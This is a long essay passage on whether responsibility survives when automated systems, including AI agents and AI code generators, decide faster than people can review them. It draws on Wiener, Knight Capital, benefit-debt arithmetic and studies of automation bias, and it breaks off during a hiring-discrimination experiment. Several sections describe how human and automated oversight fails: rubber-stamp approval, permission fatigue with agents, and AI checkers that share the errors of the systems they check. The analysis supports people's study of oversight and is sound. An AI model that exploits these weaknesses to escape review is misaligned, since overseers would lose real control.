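# Automated decisions faster than human review, and responsibility without control

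## The concern and the terms it depends on

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a transaction that a computer system makes or largely determines. Public agencies use such systems to award benefits and raise debts, and banks and insurers use them on loan applications and claims. The systems range from a fixed rule that compares two figures to a statistical model trained on past cases. Either kind can decide a case faster than a clerk can open the file. Under laws, contracts and job descriptions, a person or an office is still responsible for the outcome. The concern is that this responsibility may exist only on paper, with nobody able to question, stop or reverse the decisions before they have had their effect.

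In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies online to her city for help with her rent. Within a second, a system compares her form with a tax record and refuses her because the income figures don't match. The letter carries the name of the head of the benefits office, who has the legal power to refuse applications and is responsible for refusals under his job description. Neither he nor anyone who works for him has seen her form. The figures differ because a former employer reported her last wages twice, which a clerk would have noticed in a few minutes. She appeals, and after four months an officer corrects the mistake and the city pays what it owed her, but she has already lost the flat.

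Review means that a person examines a decision to confirm or change it. It may come before the decision takes effect, as when an officer checks a proposed refusal, or afterwards, on appeal. Reversal means undoing a decision or its consequences, and undoing the decision does not always undo the consequences. The officer who heard the appeal reversed the refusal, but nobody reversed the eviction. Timing is therefore part of effective control, which is the ability to understand a decision and to change it, or its consequences, in time. Formal responsibility, which the head of the benefits office had in full, is what law, contract or a job description assigns to a person, whether or not that person has effective control.

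Whether reviewers can keep up depends on the decision rate, which is the number of decisions a system makes in a given time, and review capacity, which is the number that the available reviewers can examine properly in that time. Even when the rate far exceeds the capacity, an office may still require a signature on every case. If the person who signs lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise, the review is nominal, commonly called a rubber stamp.

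### Wiener's argument about time

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had recognized most of this concern by the end of the 1950s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against a popular reassurance. Many people believed that nothing can come out of a machine that someone has not put into it, and inferred that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like.

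Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but understanding it may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task. People can then criticise the machine in theory, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen even if the machine is only faster than its makers, not cleverer. Wiener compared it to a driver whose car has already hit a wall by the time he reacts to what he sees and brakes. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines would have to keep pace with the machines' performance to avoid disaster.

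Wiener also argues in the article that control depends on information. Human action works by feedback, in which people act, observe the result and correct themselves. The power to change a machine's course is therefore no use to someone who does not know that the course needs changing. Wiener's example is a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he no longer senses his body's position. Lack of information disables him as thoroughly as paralysis would. An official who has full legal power to overturn any refusal, but no sign of which refusals are wrong, is in much the same condition.

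Wiener thought programming itself made matters worse, because it leaves designers and operators without a working grasp of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He had in mind the draughts programs of his day, which learned from earlier games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. He thought their makers already no longer had completely effective control over them.

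Wiener's bottle factory is the example closest to administration. An owner programs a factory for maximum output, and it makes bottles that nobody wants to buy. He may go bankrupt on the unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The process is slow enough that he could shut the plant on any morning, but he would learn of the problem too late. Speed in Wiener's sense is thus the pace at which a process accumulates consequences relative to the pace at which people learn of them. A benefits system fits this pattern if it issues wrong refusals all spring and its errors come to light when tribunals hear the first appeals in autumn.

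The comparison is limited because Wiener offered illustrations but no measurements, and because the factory owner bears the loss and will certainly find out about it in the end. When a city wrongly refuses a rent payment, the loss falls on the applicant, and the office may never learn of it if she does not appeal. Wiener advised that if an action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

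### Five senses of responsibility

Wiener wrote about control but said much less about who is responsible when it fails. "Responsibility" also has several meanings. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a philosophy blog, recalls a story by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart about a reckless and incompetent captain who lost his ship. In the story, "responsibility" refers variously to the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart and distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. For automated decisions, it helps to divide moral responsibility further, into having to answer for what happened and deserving blame for it, because the two require different amounts of control.

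Causing an outcome is the weakest sense of responsibility. Under the test that Porter and colleagues propose, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The employer who reported the wages twice, the programmer who wrote the matching rule and the manager who bought the system all pass this test. So does the system, although no one would prosecute it. Causing an outcome settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect.

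Holding a role means having the tasks and duties that go with a position. The head of the benefits office has these from the day he is appointed, before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues suggest criteria for judging whether an organisation has assigned a role sensibly. One is that the holder can carry it out with the abilities and support available. They note that it is unrealistic to expect a person to take over a self-driving vehicle instantaneously. But a person can sometimes carry out a role without doing each act himself. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) borrow the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of what it takes to see to something. The responsible person makes sure that some process will bring the result about, checks from time to time that it still works, and alters or replaces it when it does not. The head of the office could meet that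 standard without ever opening a form, as long as the checks are real and he can act on what they show.

A person may owe compensation for harm she could not control. Van de Poel and Sand imagine someone who slaps another person during a seizure and hurts him. She could not control the slap, but it seems right that she should help him and call a doctor once she has recovered. Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies*, a draft for the Council of Europe, sets out legal models for assigning such debts, based on intention, negligence, strict responsibility without fault, and compulsory insurance. When the harm is to health or property, she regards the choice among them as a matter of social policy. For violations of human rights, she writes, responsibility is widely understood as strict, so the victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. The city can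 owe the woman her arrears on similar terms.

Having to answer for an outcome requires somewhat more, but Van de Poel and Sand say that a reasonable suspicion of control is enough, without proof. The man slapped by someone having a seizure may fairly ask why, and the seizure is a good answer. By the same reasoning, the head of the benefits office cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the system made the decision. He may give that as his answer, and others may then judge how good it is.

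Of the kinds of responsibility, blame requires the most control. Van de Poel and Sand hold that people deserve blame only for what lies within their control, and they take their account of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call it guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons, even if the person could not have acted otherwise. Control over a particular consequence also requires that the person could reasonably be expected to believe that it will or may follow. The head of office had no such control over the woman's refusal. He may have had it over an earlier choice, such as switching the system on when he knew that employers often report wages twice. Philosophers call the attempt to ground responsibility in such an earlier choice "tracing". Where no one meets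 the conditions at any stage, they speak of a "responsibility gap".

### Accountability

In ordinary political talk, "accountable" is mostly a term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European institutions, Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough for an observer to establish whether a given official is accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

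Publishing data does not make an office accountable under this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine the data or demand reasons. Consequences must also be possible, since without them an official who gives an account is only supplying information. Bovens deliberately avoided the stricter word "sanctions". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often very effective at securing redress.

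Suppose the head of the benefits office has to appear before a forum of this kind. If the forum asks about the refusal, he can offer only the reasons the system recorded, because he formed none himself. If it asks why the office ran the system with that matching rule, and with so few people to hear appeals, he may have a full and honest explanation. The forum would then have learned something about how the office was managed, but the woman would still not have met anyone who had considered her case.

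Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control in general. Orders, budgets and laws control conduct beforehand, but they are not forms of accountability, which in his sense is retrospective. He allows that officials who expect questions will often adjust their policies in advance. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment, allows this too, while holding that accountability basically takes place after the event. The awkward result for fast decisions is that accountability can work well without any effective control over the decision. A tribunal can properly question the city, find against it and order payment four months after anyone could have saved the tenancy.

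### The argument

With these terms fixed, the concern can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Responsibility for a decision is more than nominal only if its holder, or someone acting for the holder, had effective control.
2. Automated systems decide faster than people can examine what they decide.
3. Adding a reviewer or a right of appeal often does not restore control.
4. Law and organisations go on naming someone as responsible.

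Therefore responsibility can survive in name alone.

Premise 1 is a claim about what responsibility requires, whereas the others are claims of fact. It applies most naturally to role, answering and blame. It doesn't cover compensation, because a city that pays the arrears settles a real debt whether or not anybody controlled the system. Answering fits only partly, because an official can fairly be asked about a decision nobody controlled, but one who knows nothing about it can do little except describe the procedure. The words "or someone acting for the holder" matter because without them every minister and chief executive would fail the test every day.

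Premises 2 and 3 together describe systems in which nobody has effective control over individual decisions. Premise 1 then implies that responsibility for those decisions is nominal, and premise 4 explains why a name remains on the letter. Premise 3 assumes more than it seems to, because there may be ways to control a decision other than examining it. An office might cap the number of refusals a system can issue in a day, or delay their effect until applicants have replied. Unless such measures also fail, the argument establishes only that case-by-case control is gone. The conclusion is only that responsibility *can* survive in name alone, which a single clear instance would prove. It leaves open how often this happens.

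Versions of the concern now come from very different sources. One is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or papal letter on doctrine, about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Paragraphs 102 to 105 define accountability and name credit and public services among the fields at issue. The pope signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, according to the Vatican bulletin that announced it (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The letter's authority is moral, so it can address what officials and lenders owe to the people they decide about, but only observation can establish how often a reviewer in a credit department really lacks control.

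Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, reach a similar position from software engineering, where AI agents now write changes to programs and a human reviewer approves them. They separate authority, the formal right to set a decision in motion, from capacity, the ability to work out within the time available what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision *D* when *D* has taken effect and no entity *E* had both:

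Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E* ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

Under this definition, a technician who understands the matching rule and an official who may overrule it do not together count as one responsible person. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that the vacuum can appear even when everyone follows the rules and every component works. They limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would have serious consequences. They derive it from assumptions about reviewers' limited time and attention, and offer schematic examples but no data on how actual reviewers behave.

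## How decisions outrun the people who review them

Premise 2, that automated systems decide faster than people can review their decisions, combines three problems. A decision may take effect before anyone can intervene (latency), decisions may be made faster than reviewers can handle them (volume), and undoing a decision may take longer than making it (reversal). These problems need different remedies. Hiring reviewers helps with volume, but not when a decision does its harm within a second. Delaying the effect of every decision helps with latency, but an office with too few reviewers will build up a queue.

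### Latency

A person can prevent a harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(judge) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

with every time counted from the decision. Noticing means learning that something may be wrong. Judging means working out what it is and what to do about it. Acting includes getting permission and waiting for the remedy to take hold. The time the computer needs to reach its decision does not appear in the condition. A system that refuses a claim in one second leaves people plenty of time if the refusal takes effect after six weeks and somebody looks at it in the first. The tenant whose rent claim failed over a duplicated wage report still had her flat when the refusal arrived. The office failed the condition because nobody opened her file until she appealed.

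In other settings, the time available for review really is short. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of military targeting, where software has cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or seconds. A person may still make the final decision, but it is doubtful how much control anyone can exercise in that time.

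Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing system ran out of control. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router split each customer order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders that it sent to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a parent order was full, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused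 a yes/no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the installation. On that server the setting still switched on Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was full.

From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders. These produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short a further $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss pushed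 it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

This is mainly a case of latency. The volume of trades was not the difficulty, because one decision to disconnect the router would have stopped all 4 million. Senior staff saw a large position building up once trading began, but judging it took longer because the account also received trades from other sources, and the monitoring screen lagged and did not display the limits that applied. Then the first attempts to act went wrong. In one, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the eventual loss works out at about $10 million for every minute they spent looking for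 the fault. Knight also could not simply reverse the trades.

The case supports premise 2 only in part. People could not keep up once the market opened at 9:30, but the first email had gone out 89 minutes earlier, and the condition was easy to meet in that time. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the episode. It also faulted Knight for having no automatic cut-off. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing enforced it. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". That seems right, but Knight's own arrangements made its staff slow. In March its chief executive had signed the yearly certificate that the SEC's market access rule requires, believing that the firm's controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges,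 in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

### Volume

People can also lose control of decisions that take effect slowly. Suppose an agency sends out 20,000 notices a week, about the rate that Australia's Robodebt scheme reached, each telling someone that they owe money. Recipients have a month to pay. A proper check, in which a reviewer opens the file, compares the records and perhaps rings the person, takes 45 minutes, so checking every notice would take 15,000 hours a week. The agency has 20 reviewers, who can each spend 30 hours a week on checks, but it would need 500 to keep up.

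These 20 people have 600 hours a week between them. They can check 800 notices properly, which is 4% of the total, or look at every notice for 1.8 minutes. Suppose that 5% of the notices are wrong, or 1,000 a week, and that a proper check catches 80% of errors. A random 4% sample will contain about 40 wrong notices, and the reviewers will catch about 32 of them. If they can find 10% of errors in 1.8 minutes, looking at every notice will catch 100 a week, but if they can find only 2%, it will catch 20. The two methods catch the same number when the short check finds 3.2% of errors, which is 4% multiplied by 80%. The agency is unlikely to know whether its reviewers would find more or less than that.

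At least 900 of the 1,000 wrong notices go out under any of these assumptions. The methods differ more in what the agency learns from them. The sample finds 32 errors in 800 files, a rate of 4%, which is close to the true rate and should cause concern. The short check, at 2% detection, finds 20 errors in 20,000 files, a rate of 0.1%, which a manager could easily take as proof that the system rarely makes mistakes. The short check also leaves a reviewer's approval on every notice.

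The agency could hold every notice until somebody had checked it properly. After one week it would have 19,200 unchecked notices, which is 24 weeks' work for its staff. The backlog would grow by the same number every week, so notices would be delayed longer and longer. An organisation in this position has to slow the system down, hire more people, or let the standard of checking fall.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this choice from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January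 2024 to April 2026.

Output did roughly double, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI. The tools caused only part of the increase. The main estimate, which controls for company-wide changes in each month, is that they raised output by a factor of about 1.5. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with, because the total rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5.

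The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that someone approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer continued to write about three reviews with comments a month, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. This pattern would fit reviewers who have a fixed amount of careful attention and approve the remaining changes without it. It is not proof, because a good engineer may read a sound change closely and have nothing to say about it, but the typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

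At first the company's review queue lengthened, until the slowest tenth of merged changes took more than 66 hours from first commit to merging. This figure then fell as the company began to use automated review and automatic approval to merge more changes without human review. Among changes that still received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

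He and colleagues cite three measures as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The merge rate slipped only from 91% to 85%, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (reverts) declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Their conclusion is reasonable, because a flood of obviously broken code would have forced people to undo more of it, but it does not show that the lost review was unnecessary. A merge is weaker evidence of quality once the company has relaxed the conditions for merging. A revert records only an error that someone noticed and chose to undo in that way, and a security hole or a tangled design may not come to light for years. The number of reverts per developer also rose, and their share fell only because the number of pull requests rose faster.

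This is one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet, so the shift may be unusually large. But mistakes that reviewers miss are easier to catch and undo in software than in many other fields, since engineers can test a program automatically and can often restore an earlier version.

### Reversal

A benefits or debt agency cannot undo the effects of a wrong notice by restoring yesterday's version of its system. Suppose that one fault causes all of the invented agency's 1,000 wrong notices a week, and that nobody recognises it for 26 weeks. By then the agency has sent 26,000 wrong notices, ignoring the few that reviewers caught. Undoing each one takes three hours, because someone has to trace what the person paid, refund it, correct the record and write to any other office that acted on the debt. That comes to 78,000 hours, so the 20 reviewers would need 130 weeks,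 or two and a half years, to undo six months of errors, and they could check nothing new during that time.

Each week the fault goes unnoticed adds five weeks of repair. If the agency starts repairs without stopping the system, its reviewers will correct 200 notices a week while the system sends out another 1,000 wrong ones.

The calculation assumes that the agency knows which notices are wrong. Properly checking all 520,000 notices to find them would take 390,000 hours, or 12 and a half years for the same staff. This is usually unnecessary, because a software fault tends to leave a pattern, and once someone understands it, a simple query can find the affected cases. The agency can then cancel the debts in bulk about as fast as it raised them, particularly if it is willing to cancel some correct ones too. Automation can therefore speed up reversals as well as decisions. But bulk cancellation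 only corrects the records. It does not repay the loan that someone took out to settle a debt they never owed, and most of the three hours is spent dealing with consequences like this.

### Checking as the scarce input

The agency's shortage of reviewers may be an instance of something more general. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as machines make work cheap to carry out, the scarce input becomes the human capacity to check it. In the simplified version of their model, tasks lie on a line from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. The costs of automating task *i* and of checking its result are

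*c*ₐ(*i*) = *i* / *K*

*c*ₕ(*i*) = *w* · *t*(*i*) / *S*

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to use it, *w* is the wage, *t*(*i*) is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and *S* is the experience of the people who check. A firm automates a task when *c*ₐ is below the wage. It can afford to check the result when *c*ₕ is below a budget *B*.

The share of tasks that firms automate is then *wK*, up to a maximum of 1, but the share that people can afford to check does not depend on *K*. If people can afford to check 40% of tasks, then with enough computing power firms will automate every task and leave 60% unchecked.

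The time *t*(*i*) ranges from milliseconds for a program that fails to compile to years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues multiply it by the wage because they count the whole period in which an error may go undetected and the checker remains answerable for it as a cost, as well as the minutes spent checking. Experience reduces this cost, since an expert can often foresee the outcome, but people gain experience by doing the work. In the model, experience (*S*) settles at the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which skill fades. If automation halves that time, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much, unless wages fall. An agency whose clerks no longer decide claims themselves might therefore find after some years that a 45-minute check takes 90 minutes.

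The budget *B* depends largely on who bears the losses from mistakes. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs the invented agency $40, checking every notice properly costs $600,000 a week and catches 800 errors, or $750 per error. An agency that counts only its own costs will spend this if a wrong notice costs it more than $750, but most of the harm falls on the person who receives the notice. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to behave the same way, hiring experts to check where liability makes failure expensive and deploying unchecked systems where the harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak. An agency could employ 500 reviewers, so the *cannot* in premise 2 often means that nobody will pay people to examine the decisions.

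The paper is theoretical and estimates none of these quantities. Its central result follows fairly directly from its equations, because *K* appears in the cost of automating but not in the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given, although in the fuller model experts' wages rise as experts become scarce. They count any check that can run as a test, such as trying a program on a set of inputs, as part of the automated work. Human checking is then by definition limited to what nobody has managed to measure, so it is unsurprising that it stays expensive. The model covers kinds of task and includes little about numbers of decisions, though Catalini and colleagues do argue that reviewers' hours cannot grow in step with the work and that organisations will have to ration checks and take samples. The software company's figures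 are consistent with this argument, but figures from one company cannot establish it.

### Automating the checks

An obvious response is to have machines do the checking as well. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), which also separates the cost of checking from the cost of production, accepts this in part, since checking that is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools should become easier as the tools improve. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects that AI will eventually both write and review academic papers, because it can produce them faster than people can read them. He thinks universities and journals should plan for this now, and that human reviewers should mostly ignore the prose, because fluent writing no longer distinguishes good work from bad.

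The invented agency illustrates the strength of the reply. If it used an automated checker that flagged 80% of the wrong notices and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones, the checker would flag 800 wrong notices and 950 correct ones each week, 1,750 in all. Checking these properly would take 44 reviewers, instead of the 500 needed to check every notice. Even the existing 20 reviewers, working through as many flagged notices as they could, would catch about 290 errors a week instead of 32, a larger improvement than training or exhortation could plausibly achieve.

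The weakness is the 200 wrong notices a week that the checker passes. That number would be small and stable if the checker's errors were unrelated to those of the first system. But a checker that reads the same tax record will confirm the same duplicated wages, and one built in the same way as the first system may fail on the same unusual cases. Catalini and colleagues call AI checking of AI an illusion for this reason. Replacing people with computing power pushes the measured cost of checking towards zero, so more work appears to have passed inspection, while errors common to both systems go through. Their equations represent this with a penalty for shared errors, which they assume, without measuring it, to be much greater than 1.

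Some evidence comes from scientific peer review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for one of each. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human would. These figures measure overlap in what reviewers find, and overlap in what they miss could be larger or smaller. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey about AI reviews at a large AI conference, in which 53.9% of respondents found the reviews useful but 49.4% thought they had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, not counts of errors, though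 the respondents had seen both kinds of review.

How much checking can be automated also depends on the field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, regard software as something of an exception, because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to check the output. Decisions on benefits and debts fall somewhere between. A computer can check the arithmetic and whether two records agree, but finding out whether the records are true, or deciding whether a person's circumstances call for an exception, may require a telephone call and some judgement.

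People would then have three kinds of work left: settling the cases the checker flags, establishing facts that no record contains, and looking for faults that nobody has thought to test for. The last is the hardest to staff. Once someone at the benefits office realises that employers sometimes report wages twice, the office can write a test for it, and reviewers no longer need to look for it. The remaining faults are scattered among the notices the checker has passed. In the invented agency, the checker passes 18,250 notices a week, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who checks them properly will open about 114 files for each error found, which takes nearly three weeks of careful work.

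## Why a reviewer can be present without being in control

The calculations for the invented debt agency assumed that a reviewer who has 45 minutes for a notice will spend them checking it and can withdraw it if it is wrong. Neither is certain. According to the first half of premise 3, adding a reviewer often does not restore control. If so, the agency could hire all 500 reviewers it needs and still send out wrong notices signed by them.

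Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for systems that include a person only as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". Wagner wanted a separate term because some legal safeguards apply only to decisions in which no human takes part, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by adding someone to sign off on the decisions.

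Wagner gives the example of border guards. Police forces use software to analyse airline booking records, sometimes together with social media data bought from private companies. The software estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to some group of criminals. Officers set a probability threshold, and a guard at the border searches the passengers who score above it. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, has said that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that guards get much longer to assess what the software suggests. The police also use the searches to test the software. A search that finds nothing is as useful for this as one that finds drugs, so a guard who skips a search because the suggestion looks silly spoils the test.

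The evidence for this example is thin. The 12 seconds are an average for travellers in general, and Wagner's claim that officers hardly ever ignore a suggestion rests on conversations with people who know the field. The guard can find out by searching that a traveller is innocent and let them go, but by then the traveller has already suffered the harm, which is the search itself.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Review is more likely to be nominal if the reviewer has little time for each case, lacks the qualifications for it, or gets little support in work that demands long concentration and may involve disturbing material. The same is true if the reviewer has to adapt to the system instead of the other way round, or bears heavy personal liability, since the employer may then want the reviewer more to take the blame than to make decisions. The last two criteria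 are whether the reviewer has access to all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change the decision and regularly use it.

All seven are matters of degree, and Wagner sets no thresholds. The demand for regular disagreement is especially hard to apply, because how often a reviewer should disagree depends on how often the system is wrong. A perfect reviewer will agree with the system 95% of the time if 5% of the agency's notices are wrong, but 99.9% of the time if one in a thousand is wrong, which is almost impossible to tell from approving everything. A rate of agreement therefore means little until someone has estimated the system's error rate by checking a sample properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the reviewers' agreements for this reason. Reviewers could meet a quota of disagreements by objecting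 at random, although a quota would be easier to set up than an audit.

### How review becomes nominal

Some reviewers have too little time to take control. In the studies of partly self-driving cars that Wagner cites, drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control after the automation handed over, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver with three seconds to prevent a collision is there mainly to reassure the public and, Wagner suggests, to be held liable afterwards.

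A shortage of time can make review nominal even without an algorithm. In 2010 Americans learned that mortgage company employees had been signing foreclosure affidavits in bulk, swearing to facts in files they had not read. The practice became known as robo-signing, but the signers were people with more documents to sign than anyone could read. An automated system can add to the volume, but it also gives the reviewer a ready-made answer, which creates problems that extra time may not solve.

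The best known of these is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for errors, because a machine produced it. It leads to errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) concludes from work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) and later research that an automated aid may replace one set of errors with another instead of reducing the total, and that training weakens the bias without removing it. He also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where the police officers overseeing the system judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, although nobody had ordered them to believe it.

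*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, in which time pressure had no significant effect on how often participants followed wrong advice from an AI system. This may be partly because of how the experiment simulated time pressure, and automation bias was not the main bias at work in the experiment. Time pressure did seem to make the consequences of following wrong advice worse, since performance in those cases fell by more than time pressure alone would explain. The AI's help also appeared to reduce the general decline that time pressure caused when participants worked without it. A hurried reviewer with a good system may thus do better than a hurried reviewer without one, but considerably worse on the cases that review is meant to catch, where the system is wrong.

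Attention also fades when there is little to find. Once an automated checker has removed the obvious errors, even the agency reviewer who checks every file properly may work for nearly three weeks between errors. Each sound notice gives the reviewer a small reason to check the next one less carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result calibration debt, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Routine success widens the gap, and serious failures may be too rare to close it. They present this as a way of thinking about the problem and do not measure the gap.

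People who use AI agents may be in the same position. An agent carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself, but may stop to ask permission before, say, deleting a file. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests make people scrutinize each one less until they approve by reflex, and that this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. The person approving is often an ordinary user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that companies disclose that their chatbots make mistakes and recommend that users check important information, which leaves much of the oversight to the customer. How well customers do it is uncertain, because research on how people oversee AI systems at work has only just begun, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Counting approvals would not show how well they do it either, since even a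 careful user approves nearly everything when few requests are dangerous.

A reviewer who has time and is paying attention may still lack the facts. If a clerk at the benefits office sees only the application and the tax record, she can confirm that the two income figures differ, as the system flagged, but she cannot find out that an employer reported the same wages twice. Sometimes the system also determines which cases reach the reviewer. At Facebook, as Wagner described it in 2019, software selected which complaints went to a moderator, partly by counting how many users had complained. Moderators had a few seconds to correct each item the software sent them, and they could do nothing about the complaints it held back.

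The research that Green reviews gives little support for the common remedy of having the system explain itself. Explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and in some studies they led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Showing people more of how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. An explanation would not have helped the clerk in the rent case either. She needed to know whether the record was true, and an explanation would have shown her only how the system got from that record to the refusal, a step it performed correctly.

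Disagreeing may also take more work than agreeing. Suppose the agency lets reviewers approve a notice with one click but requires a written reason and a supervisor's consent to withdraw it, which takes 18 minutes. A reviewer who has 1.8 minutes per notice then has to give up ten other notices for every objection. The rule stops reviewers from cancelling debts on a whim, but it also makes agreeing easier than objecting, whatever the file contains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking for a documented reason for agreement as well. That would even out the effort, but it would slow everyone down, and a reviewer could soon learn to paste in the same sentence each time.

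Managers can create a similar pressure by setting targets for how many notices reviewers clear or how closely their decisions match the system's. A correct objection then counts against the reviewer who makes it, so formal authority to overrule the system gives reviewers very little control in practice.

Reviewers lose their skill last and slowly, and timesheets don't show the loss as they would a shortage of time. Green refers to Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the ironies of automation. An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes, which is harder than doing the task. They also get less practice at it. The previous section described an economic model in which checking becomes more expensive as experience fades, and Reid and colleagues expect the same loss of experience among people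 who oversee AI agents.

### Recruiters and lenders

If reviews were nominal only because reviewers were lazy or afraid, reviewers with real authority and a financial reason to get things right should do well. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested something close to this in an experiment with 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

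The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for performance at work. Each also received a loan of 100 units, saw it grow to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would perform or repay well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left gender and nationality out.

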